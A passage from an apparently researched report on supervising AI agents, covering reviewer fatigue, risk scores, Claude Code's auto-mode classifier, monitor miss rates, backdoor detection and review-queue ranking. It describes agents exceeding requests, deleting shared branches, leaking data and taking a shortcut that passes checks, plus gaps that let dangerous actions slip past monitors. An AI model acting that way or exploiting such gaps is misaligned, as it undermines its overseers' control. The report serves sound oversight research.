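| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Share of the excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The second group is the closest to routing by risk. Its members had nearly half as many prompts as the first group and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight. But they blocked slightly fewer of the excessive actions, a difference that could easily be chance.

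The third group did worst, although its members had written the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

Yan's results are a reason not to expect too much from a shorter queue, but they don't refute the case for one. A session of about 11 minutes with 18 prompts leaves little time for fatigue to build up, so cutting the prompts to ten could not reduce it much. A reasonable person might also welcome some of the excessive actions. All 31 members of the third group who had to decide on a call to the airport approved it. Buying $12 of travel insurance without being asked is much less serious than wiping a database. Assignment to the third group was also not fully random, because Yan added participants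 to it after the first round of recruitment.

### Reviewing a finished piece of work

Reviewers who have several minutes for one piece of work do better, though still not well. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automated tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

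Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A routing system that called for a second reviewer only when the first felt unsure would therefore have missed most of these failures.

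Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners resolved 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Success was not clearly related to how often participants used AI agents. An organisation that sends an action to whichever reviewer is free may lose much of the benefit of review if that person does not know the subject.

A visible error made people more alert, but the effect may have been brief. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, participants caught it 12 times out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it once out of 11 times. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

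Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants who resolved the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for the other participants. They may have been reading or thinking. The observers in Denver had the same difficulty interpreting inactivity, because controllers looked idle while silently studying a crossing. A supervisor who measured reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could reward the ones who check least.

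### What reviewers can find in the records

A reviewer can also look at an agent's work after the agent has finished. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, reports fieldwork by the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists run the agents, then examine the results and the records of how the agents reached them, rather than approving actions as they happen.

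In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average the data for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's final numbers fell within the permitted range and it passed. The scientists discovered the error only from the records. A reviewer who checked only the result would have approved it, though the same method could have given a wrong answer with other flies.

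However, reading the records takes time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The log ran to 7,230 words. A person reading at 238 words a minute, an estimate of average adult reading speed, would need about half an hour to read it.

The laboratory's lead researcher on the project had a quicker way to check another task, on fly leg movement. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but only because someone who understands flies chose what to show. It would also miss some errors, such as labels that are off by one video frame.

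The fieldwork covers one laboratory, whose staff were unusually attentive reviewers because they were studying agents. It cannot show how often errors like these occur, but it does show that the information a reviewer needs may be absent from both the prompt and the result.

### How many agents one person can follow

In the early 2000s, long before AI agents existed, robotics researchers estimated how many robots one person could supervise. They based the estimate on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need attention.

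number of robots = (time it can work alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The operator attends to the other robots while the first one works alone. If an agent runs for three minutes between actions that need approval, and each approval takes two minutes, one person can handle 3 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2.5 agents. If the agent instead runs for an hour between plans that need approval, and each approval takes ten minutes, one person can handle 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7. Reviewing larger decisions less often can therefore let a person supervise more agents, even if each decision takes five times as long.

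Later researchers using simulated drones found that the simple formula was too generous because it ignored waiting. A drone may have to wait while the operator deals with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Developers who run several coding agents describe the same problem. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 of them, most of whom ran two to four agents at a time. The developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the fastest response.

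Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, developers ran an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest moment, up from 2.3, and completed 63% more tasks per minute. But neither their sense of control nor their perceived success in redirecting the agents improved significantly. The tasks also did not require them to review the code, so the study doesn't show whether the dashboard would help people check more agents' work.

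The robot formula has the same limitation. It assumes that a neglected machine gradually becomes less useful, as when a robot reaches its destination and sits idle. But a coding agent can work well for 50 minutes and then delete a database. The formula can estimate how many agents a reviewer can keep up with, but not how many they can supervise safely.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

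Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than a person can read, so reviewers turn to shortcuts such as trusting code that passes its tests. Because they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation needed to spot a serious error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for its failures.

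Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more such plans, even if nobody intends it, and these plans are harder to review critically.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's figures and the surveys support the claim that people stop looking closely at prompts. They do not show that reviewers lose skill over months, because none of these studies followed the same people for that long. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from other kinds of automation, or from uses of AI such as essay writing. The feedback loop is plausible but still needs to be tested with agents.

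Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. Another is that better displays would help. They partly accept this, but argue that a display cannot make up for long shifts or a reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows how large the effect is.

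The proposed remedies include reviewing related actions in batches, enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, and separating reviewers from those who benefit from an approval. Rotating people adds work, as moving a sector boundary does in air traffic control.

They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic's vendor did. An organisation could test its own staff this way to find out whether its reviewers are closer to 14% or 50%. Twenty planted errors per reviewer would usually distinguish those two rates. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. Reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors and still miss the real ones.

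### Dropping reviewers or asking them less often

Anthropic's experiment strongly supports ending human review of agents' routine commands, provided that a check as good as Anthropic's replaces it. For rare, high-stakes actions, whether to end human review depends on how many of the check's misses a reviewer could catch.

In the invented payment agent example, each review takes five minutes and one change in 200 has a $50,000 fault. Without an automated check, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the faults prevents about $400 of harm an hour, so even a poor reviewer is worth having. If an automated check first stops 89% of the faults, and the reviewer catches 5.2% of the rest, as Anthropic's testers did, the reviewer prevents about $17 of harm an hour. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour is then worth paying only if they catch at least 18% of the faults the check misses.

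Nobody has measured whether people could reach 18% if they saw only a few important actions. The 39% in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment is encouraging because those defects had also got past automated tests, but the tests were basic and the defects had not got past an AI check. Yan's second group shows that a shorter queue may not help by itself. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code despite explicit warnings from a monitor.

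The evidence is somewhat better for asking people about larger decisions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, in a study with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve people's ability to correct such actions, once visible, as much. The benefit seems to come mostly from preventing bad actions, which is consistent with Claude Code's users rejecting 39% of plans.

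A plan is only useful if the agent follows it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with their agents, watched them work and checked the results. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the findings, some of the developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. This is risky because an agent can skip a step that its reviewer takes for granted, as the fruit fly agent shows. An organisation that reviews plans therefore also needs software that stops or flags an agent when it departs from the approved plan.

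Who or what selects the decisions for review also matters. If reviewers see only the actions that the check blocks, they can correct its false alarms but will never see the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. To catch those, an organisation has to select some actions by a different rule, such as reviewing every change to a live database regardless of the check's result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Claude Code also returns to manual approval when the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

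A variation on Anthropic's experiment could test this directly. One group of testers would decide whether to approve every command, as before. Another would see only five consequential actions per session, each with an explanation of what it would change. One of the five would be a planted danger that the check had missed. If the true detection rates were 17% and 34%, about 100 testers in each group would usually be enough to show the difference.

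## Tests of risk scores for AI agents' actions

Routing by risk can only help with dangers that the risk score detects. Researchers and AI companies have tested many such scores since 2025, and the results depend heavily on the test cases. In published tests, the check in Claude Code's auto mode missed from about 6% to 81% of dangerous actions.

### What a score can use

The simplest input is the type of action. Reading a file changes nothing, while a shell command can do almost anything. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also considers whether an action can be undone and whom it affects. An unneeded action that can be undone gets a weight of 1 if it affects only the user (reading the wrong file, for example) and 3 if it affects other people. One that cannot be undone gets 9 if it affects only the user and 27 if it affects other people or moves money. The researchers chose these weights,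 so a weight of 27 does not mean 27 times the damage of a weight of 1.

The same action can be right or wrong depending on who has permitted it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this with sets of cases that differ only in the evidence of permission, such as who granted it or how far it extends. A check that always approves, or always refuses, gets half the cases wrong.

The same upload can be routine or a leak, depending on where the data goes. By August 2026, Anthropic had therefore given auto mode's check information on whether code was going to a public, private or trusted place. The check also receives information on whether a command would wipe out unsaved work.

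A score can also measure how far an action departs from the user's request. Under the rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), "go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, but a question, silence or an earlier approval for different work does not. An agent also oversteps under these rules if it tidies code it wasn't asked to change, even if the code improves.

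Finally, earlier steps can make a later one riskier. An agent may have a legitimate reason to read customer records, such as summarising feedback, but its next email could leak those records. *SafetyDrift* (2026) therefore tracks a session's exposure to sensitive data, the power of the tools in use and whether the agent's actions can be reversed.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check as it worked at launch:

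1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a language model with written instructions. It first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
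4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. It applies the rules for blocking, then the exceptions, then the evidence of what the user wanted.
5. If the answer is still to block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

Auto mode has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete copies on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

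The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing its way past the check, and leaving out the results keeps out instructions that an attacker may have hidden in a file or web page. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

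The outcome is a decision to allow or block, so it can trigger a review but cannot rank two blocked actions for a reviewer who has time for only one. Anthropic has a severity scale from 0 to 10, on which deleting rows from a live database rates 7, but it used this scale to grade sessions after they ended.

### One classifier, very different miss rates

Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions.

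| Test | Quick answer only | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff: safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic chose this because it wanted to interrupt users less. An organisation with enough reviewers could instead send them everything the quick answer flags, roughly 850 of 10,000 actions.

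The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later worked with Anthropic to attack the check with synthetic cases. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

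*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, found far more misses. Its tasks were deliberately ambiguous about how much the agent was allowed to change. The system let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. An agent that cannot find the usual command can often get the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did assess, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

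These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were chosen to be difficult. But they mean an organisation can't apply the miss rate from a vendor's test to its own agents, especially if its users tend to give vague instructions.

### Turan's 125 labelled actions

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a risk score from 0 to 100 on 125 actions by coding agents. Turan labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set is small and deliberately weighted towards hard cases, with 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised or hostile ones, such as a delete command hidden in encoded text. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Anthropic's language model Haiku scored the rest. Actions that score at or above a set threshold go to a person, and the others run.

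Turan assigned a penalty of 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting an action run that needed approval, and 50 for letting one run that should have been blocked. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything. To catch every dangerous action, people would have had to review about 100% of the safe ones too.

This result depends heavily on the costs and on the mix of actions. Letting one of the 31 worst actions run costs more than reviewing all 42 safe ones. In everyday work, perhaps 10 of 10,000 actions belong in the worst group. Escalating all 10,000 would then cost 10,000, while letting them all run would cost 500.

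Turan also plotted a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the score performs at every threshold. Coverage is the share of actions that run without review, and risk is the share of those actions that are dangerous. The area under the curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, so a random ranking would have an area of about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30. Turan's score had an area of 0.374.

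The score therefore ranked actions much better than chance, but at least one dangerous action scored about as low as the safest ones. Raising the threshold from 10 to 35 would cut the share of safe actions flagged from 88% to 26%, but could increase the number of dangerous actions missed.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows the same trade-off in scores based on two language models. At thresholds that gave no false alarms in 96 harmless cases, one score missed 75.0% of 48 unauthorised actions and the other missed 62.5%.

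The labels are a further source of uncertainty, because people can disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions as three simulated reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

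A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 means the raters agreed 76% of the time. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. The majority matched Turan's own label for 74% of the actions.

The simulated reviewers had different attitudes to risk by design, so 0.52 does not estimate how closely trained people with a shared policy would agree. An organisation should measure agreement among its own reviewers. If they often disagree about an action, no score for it can match all their judgements.

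### Why most escalations are false alarms

Dangerous actions are much rarer in everyday work than in Turan's set. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a score flags 90% of them and 1% of the safe ones. Reviewers then receive nine dangerous actions and about 100 safe ones, so about 8% of the actions they review are dangerous. The remaining dangerous action runs without review.

The score is still useful. At two minutes each, 109 reviews take 3.6 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. Using Turan's costs, if all ten dangerous actions were in the worst group, the total cost would be 159, compared with 500 for letting everything run. But this assumes that reviewers recognise all nine dangerous actions among the 109. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would stop about one.

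A test set with many dangerous cases hides how often alarms would be false if such cases were rare. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the agents' runs had failed, and 97% to 99% of the alarms were correct. One detector caught 63.2% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs. At those rates, 25% of its alarms would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% would be correct if one in 100 failed.

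The paper recommends choosing a threshold by how many alerts the staff can handle. The 50 agents in the opening example would take ten hours to produce 10,000 actions, and three reviewers could do 900 reviews in that time. They could therefore use a much lower threshold than one that sends them 109 actions, and would probably catch more of the dangerous actions.

### Good ranking, poor alarms

Researchers usually use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, to measure how well a score ranks cases. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a high AUROC does not guarantee useful alarms, as Gao (2026) found in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Gao used probes, which estimate risk from a model's internal activity, to predict whether an agent that had just read an attacker's planted instruction would obey it.

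AUROC reflects performance across all thresholds, including many that would send reviewers far more cases than they could handle. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but their actual false alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%.

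These results come from one small model and slightly fewer dangerous cases than Gao had planned. Probes improved detection on two other datasets, and Gao does not conclude that they are useless.

False alarms also build up over a long task. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice, alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for data leaks and found at least one alarm in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if alarms were independent.

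Small tests don't provide enough data to set a strict threshold. By Gao's formula, developers need at least 59 independent safe tasks to be 95% confident that false alarms will stay below 5%, and at least 299 for a 1% limit. Steps from the same task do not count as independent cases.

### Scores as probabilities

A score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the actions it rates at a 20% chance of harm turn out to be harmful. Calibration matters when reviewers have to choose between agents. A score could rank each agent's own actions correctly but exaggerate one agent's risk tenfold, which would draw reviewers away from riskier actions by other agents.

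The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that researchers group predictions by their stated probability, then average the gaps between those probabilities and the actual results. *NEXUS* (2026) measured this error for a risk score on 128 test cases. Adjusting the raw probabilities to fit known outcomes reduced the error substantially. Turan did not test calibration, so an 80 on that scale does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm.

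Even a well-calibrated score can be badly wrong if the share of dangerous actions changes. Suppose developers calibrate a score on a test set in which half the actions are dangerous, and it gives an action a 90% chance of being dangerous. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous in everyday use, the true chance is about 0.9%, assuming that dangerous and safe actions otherwise look the same as in the test. The score would still rank actions in the same order, but anyone using the 90% to decide whether an action is worth reviewing would greatly overestimate the risk.

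### Warning in time

A warning has to come while someone can still act on it. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models as monitors on 1,139 simulated tasks, all heading for irreversible harm. The best model, GPT-4o, identified the risk correctly and stopped the agent at the right time in 40.74% of the tasks. On average, the models stopped the agent before the first sign of danger in 46.6% of the tasks and too late in less than 1%.

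Many of the models relied on alarming words to spot danger. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, the openly available models did much worse. Most of the 16 models were old by late 2026, so current ones may do better.

Waiting for more evidence improves accuracy but leaves less time to respond. In *JANUS* (2026), attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on average when the monitor could use only the first quarter of a run, and 7.2% when it could use the whole run.

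*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether an agent would fail its task, rather than whether it would cause harm. It caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the type of task, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. In one example, the alert came at step 13 of 20. Some older methods also caught most failures, but usually just before the end of the run.

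Tests should report the warning time in minutes as well as steps, because seven steps might take one agent an hour and another 20 seconds.

### New models and new tasks

A score may also fail on agents it was not trained on. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, used 1,198 runs with six language models to train and test detectors for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in an agent. Detectors trained on one model were 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, which is no better than guessing because half of the runs had a backdoor. Accuracy fell partly because normal timing varied widely between models. A detector trained on all six models and given the model's identity was 90.6% accurate, but this result does not show how accurate it would be on a model outside those six.

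Other researchers found much smaller losses. *OpenClawBench* (2026) left one model out of its detector's training data, and the detector scored only 0.026 lower on that model, although the labels came from a language model. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a system for predicting whether agents would succeed had an AUROC of 0.795 to 0.835 on unfamiliar models and about 0.86 on familiar ones. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, however, it did no better than an untrained version. Giving an existing agent a new kind of work may therefore reduce a score's accuracy more than replacing the agent's model would.

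A threshold can fail on new data even if the score ranked cases well during development. *Trust No Tool* (2026) fixed its thresholds, then tested them on 1,040 harmful episodes from other collections. Its own detector caught 99.5%, but a simpler statistical model with an AUROC of 0.92 caught only 18.5%. Filters made for chatbots may also work poorly on agents. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that one such filter caught less than 10% of the dangers in agents' runs.

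Probes that read a model's internal activity have another weakness, because updating the model can change that activity. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that compressing a model had little effect on the probes, but further training often made them less accurate.

### The errors nobody sees

If people review only the 109 actions above the threshold in the base-rate example and recognise every dangerous one, the organisation will record nine dangerous actions, all with high scores, and no misses. Its records would be the same whether the other 9,891 actions included one dangerous action or 50, unless someone discovered some of the damage.

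Risk scores have a selective-label problem, because people learn whether an action was dangerous only if it scored high enough for them to check it. Retraining can make this worse if developers treat unreviewed actions as safe, because that trains the score to repeat its mistakes.

The problem also affects published results. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

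OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a restricted environment without review. A separate model reviewed the other 720 and refused seven, and in three of those cases the agent stopped to ask the user. These numbers show how rarely the system interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it let through. As *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out, the rates at which a check allows and blocks actions are not error rates. Estimating errors requires examples with known answers or independent judgements.

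Developers can create such examples. OpenAI's check caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request. But synthetic examples include only the dangers their designers thought of.

Sharma and colleagues instead test each check on actions that no agent has proposed. In one of their 97 tasks, an agent has to raise a scheduled rent payment to 1,200. The researchers gave five checks this amount and several wrong ones, such as 0.01. One check, Progent, allowed them all. A test using only the agent's proposed actions would not have revealed this if the agent had entered the right amount. Another check, Auto mode, allowed 1,200 and refused the only two wrong amounts on which it gave a decision.

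This method finds misses that would not appear in ordinary records, but it depends on correct labels. Only 27% of the labels were confirmed using the rules of the original tasks. The rest follow from how Sharma and colleagues built their test.

### When single scores don't add up

Adding up individual agents' scores underestimates the risk when their actions cause harm only in combination, as in the earlier example of the supplier's false bank details. If each of those three actions is given a 0.1% chance of harm, the total is 0.3%, even though together they make a theft almost certain.

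Delegation can hide this kind of risk. When an agent gives part of its task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. The second agent then appears to have full permission, even if the user never asked for that work. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, and that agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent. These checks work only for handoffs that the system detects.

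Agents can also share a fault. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of a serious failure each day. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a day whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is less than one in a billion. If they all come from a single fault in a model the agents share, there is a 1% chance each day that all 50 fail at once. Fifty simultaneous failures could do far more than 50 times the harm of one, for example by overwhelming the reviewers or by damaging both a database and its backup.

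A shared fault also makes agents less useful as checks on one another. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of dangers would together miss 1%. If both use the same model and miss the same cases, they still miss 10%, and their agreement can falsely reassure reviewers. When a reviewer finds a fault in one agent's model or tools, the organisation should therefore raise the risk scores of every other agent that uses the faulty component.

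## Models of what to send to a reviewer who tires

A risk score estimates how dangerous an action is, but a reviewer needs more than that to decide what to check first. A ten-minute check takes as long as five two-minute ones, and a reviewer who has already checked 50 actions may miss what is wrong with the next. Researchers have modelled these trade-offs for AI agents, online content moderation and fraud detection. Almost all of their results come from calculation or simulation, so the results depend on the models' assumptions about people.

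### Harm prevented per minute

The formula used to compare the customer-reply agent with the payment agent can also rank single actions. An action's priority is the chance of harm, times the size of the harm, times the chance that review prevents it, divided by the review time. This is the expected harm prevented per minute of review.

The table compares two actions, with invented figures.

| | Database change | Customer refund |
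|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Size of harm | 100 | 5 |
| Chance that review prevents it | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Minutes per review | 10 | 2 |
| Expected harm without review | 2 | 1 |
| Harm prevented per minute | 0.16 | 0.45 |

The refund deserves attention first, even though the database change has twice the expected harm, because refunds are quicker to check. In ten minutes, a reviewer could check five such refunds and prevent 4.5 units of harm, or check one such database change and prevent 1.6.

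The argument for the rule is that moving a minute of review from a low-priority action to an unchecked action with a higher priority prevents more harm. The best plan is therefore to review actions from highest priority to lowest until time runs out.

Facebook has used a similar measure for posts that people review. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) calls it "review value" and defines it as the bad experiences that a review prevents relative to its cost and effort. A simple version combines a post's predicted views, severity and review time.

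### Reviews that cannot change the outcome

The chance that review prevents harm is easy to overestimate, because a reviewer can know something useful without changing the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that consulting a person has value only if some answer they might give would change the action taken.

For example, suppose that letting a dangerous action run is 50 times as bad as stopping a safe one. It then makes sense to block any action with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. A review that lowers the estimate from 30% to 10% is informative, but the action stays blocked.

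Shah and colleagues tested the idea with an AI model and five radiologists who had read the same 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. They first gave equal value to correctly finding disease and correctly ruling it out. Under that weighting, the cases where a radiologist most improved the model's prediction tended to be those where the radiologist helped the decision most, with an average correlation of 0.48.

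They then kept the same radiologists and X-rays and changed only the value of the outcomes. A correct all-clear became worth five times as much as a correct finding of disease, so a finding of disease was justified only when its probability was above five-sixths. In 97.4% of the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist now had no estimated influence on the best decision.

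An organisation that sends reviewers the cases where people and software disagree most could therefore waste much of the reviewers' time. It should first decide what happens to each action if nobody reviews it. The priority formula assumes that the action would run. If the action would stay blocked instead, a review helps by releasing safe work, and the organisation should rank it by how much harm further delay would do.

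### Where the ranking works and where it fails

Ranking by harm prevented per minute is close to optimal when the actions are independent, the reviewer's accuracy is fixed and each review is short compared with the shift. The remaining loss comes from time left over at the end. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes and only the two actions in the table. A reviewer who follows the rule checks the refund first and has eight minutes left, too few for the database change. Reviewing the refund prevents 0.9 units of harm, while reviewing the database change instead would have prevented 1.6. Over a shift of 200 reviews, a single loss of this kind is negligible.

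If the actions are paused, their order matters even when the reviewer will get to all of them. The organisation can rank them by the loss from each minute of delay divided by the review time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of ranking is optimal when the loss from waiting grows at a known, steady rate. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts it to online comments whose toxicity a model can only predict.

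The ranking can fail when actions have deadlines. Suppose the database change will run in ten minutes unless someone stops it, while the refund can wait an hour. Checking the database change first leaves time for both and prevents 2.5 units of harm, whereas checking the refund first leaves too little time for the database change and prevents only 0.9.

The ranking can also fail when the size of the harm becomes clearer with time. Gocmen and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, give an example from content moderation. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers have time for only one post. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm a period for five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units of harm in its first period. After that, it is equally likely to do no more harm or to go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods.

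Ranking by current cost or by expected total cost puts every new video first, so the text posts go unreviewed and the average cost is 10 units a period. If reviewers instead wait one period and check a video only if it has gone viral, they have time for a text post in half of the periods, and the average cost falls to 8.

Gocmen and colleagues turned this into a practical rule that limits how far a small chance of enormous future harm can raise a post's rank. In simulations with real YouTube viewing histories and invented chances of a violation, the rule required 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing methods. An AI agent's intentions may also become clearer after its next step, but waiting is safe only if someone can undo that step.

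Shared context also complicates the ranking. Suppose two actions by the same agent would each prevent 1 unit of harm if reviewed, and each review takes five minutes, four of them spent reading the agent's history. Ranked separately, each action has a priority of 0.2 units a minute, below an unrelated action at 0.25. Reviewed together, they take six minutes because the reviewer reads the history only once. The pair then prevents 0.33 units a minute, so the reviewer should start with it.

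Agents can also compete for the same person in ways that scoring each agent separately doesn't capture. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. In its example, task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer. Task B is less urgent and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

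A score computed from each task alone could not produce both orders, because A and B are the same in each case. But the wrong choice raises the cost by only about 4% in the three-task case, so a simple ranking may still be a reasonable approximation. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each task in a pair delays the other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. Their model assumes the person's answers are always correct.

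Ranking works worst for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows their probability well enough. If an organisation has seen no disaster in 10,000 similar actions, the true chance could be about 3 in 10,000 or one in a billion. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of a million units and a five-minute review has a 50% chance of preventing it. The priority, measured as expected loss prevented per minute of review, is between 0.0001 and 30, which could put the action at the bottom of the queue or the top. It would be safer to require a review every time or to remove the agent's permission to take such actions.

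### When each review makes the next one worse

These rankings treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, possibly because they were tired. Many models of escalation leave out this decline. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), for example, assumes perfect reviewers. It suggests adding fatigue as an extension, since too much escalation could then cause mistakes as well as delay.

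Turan added fatigue to a simulation based on the 125 labelled coding actions. The reviewer's reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

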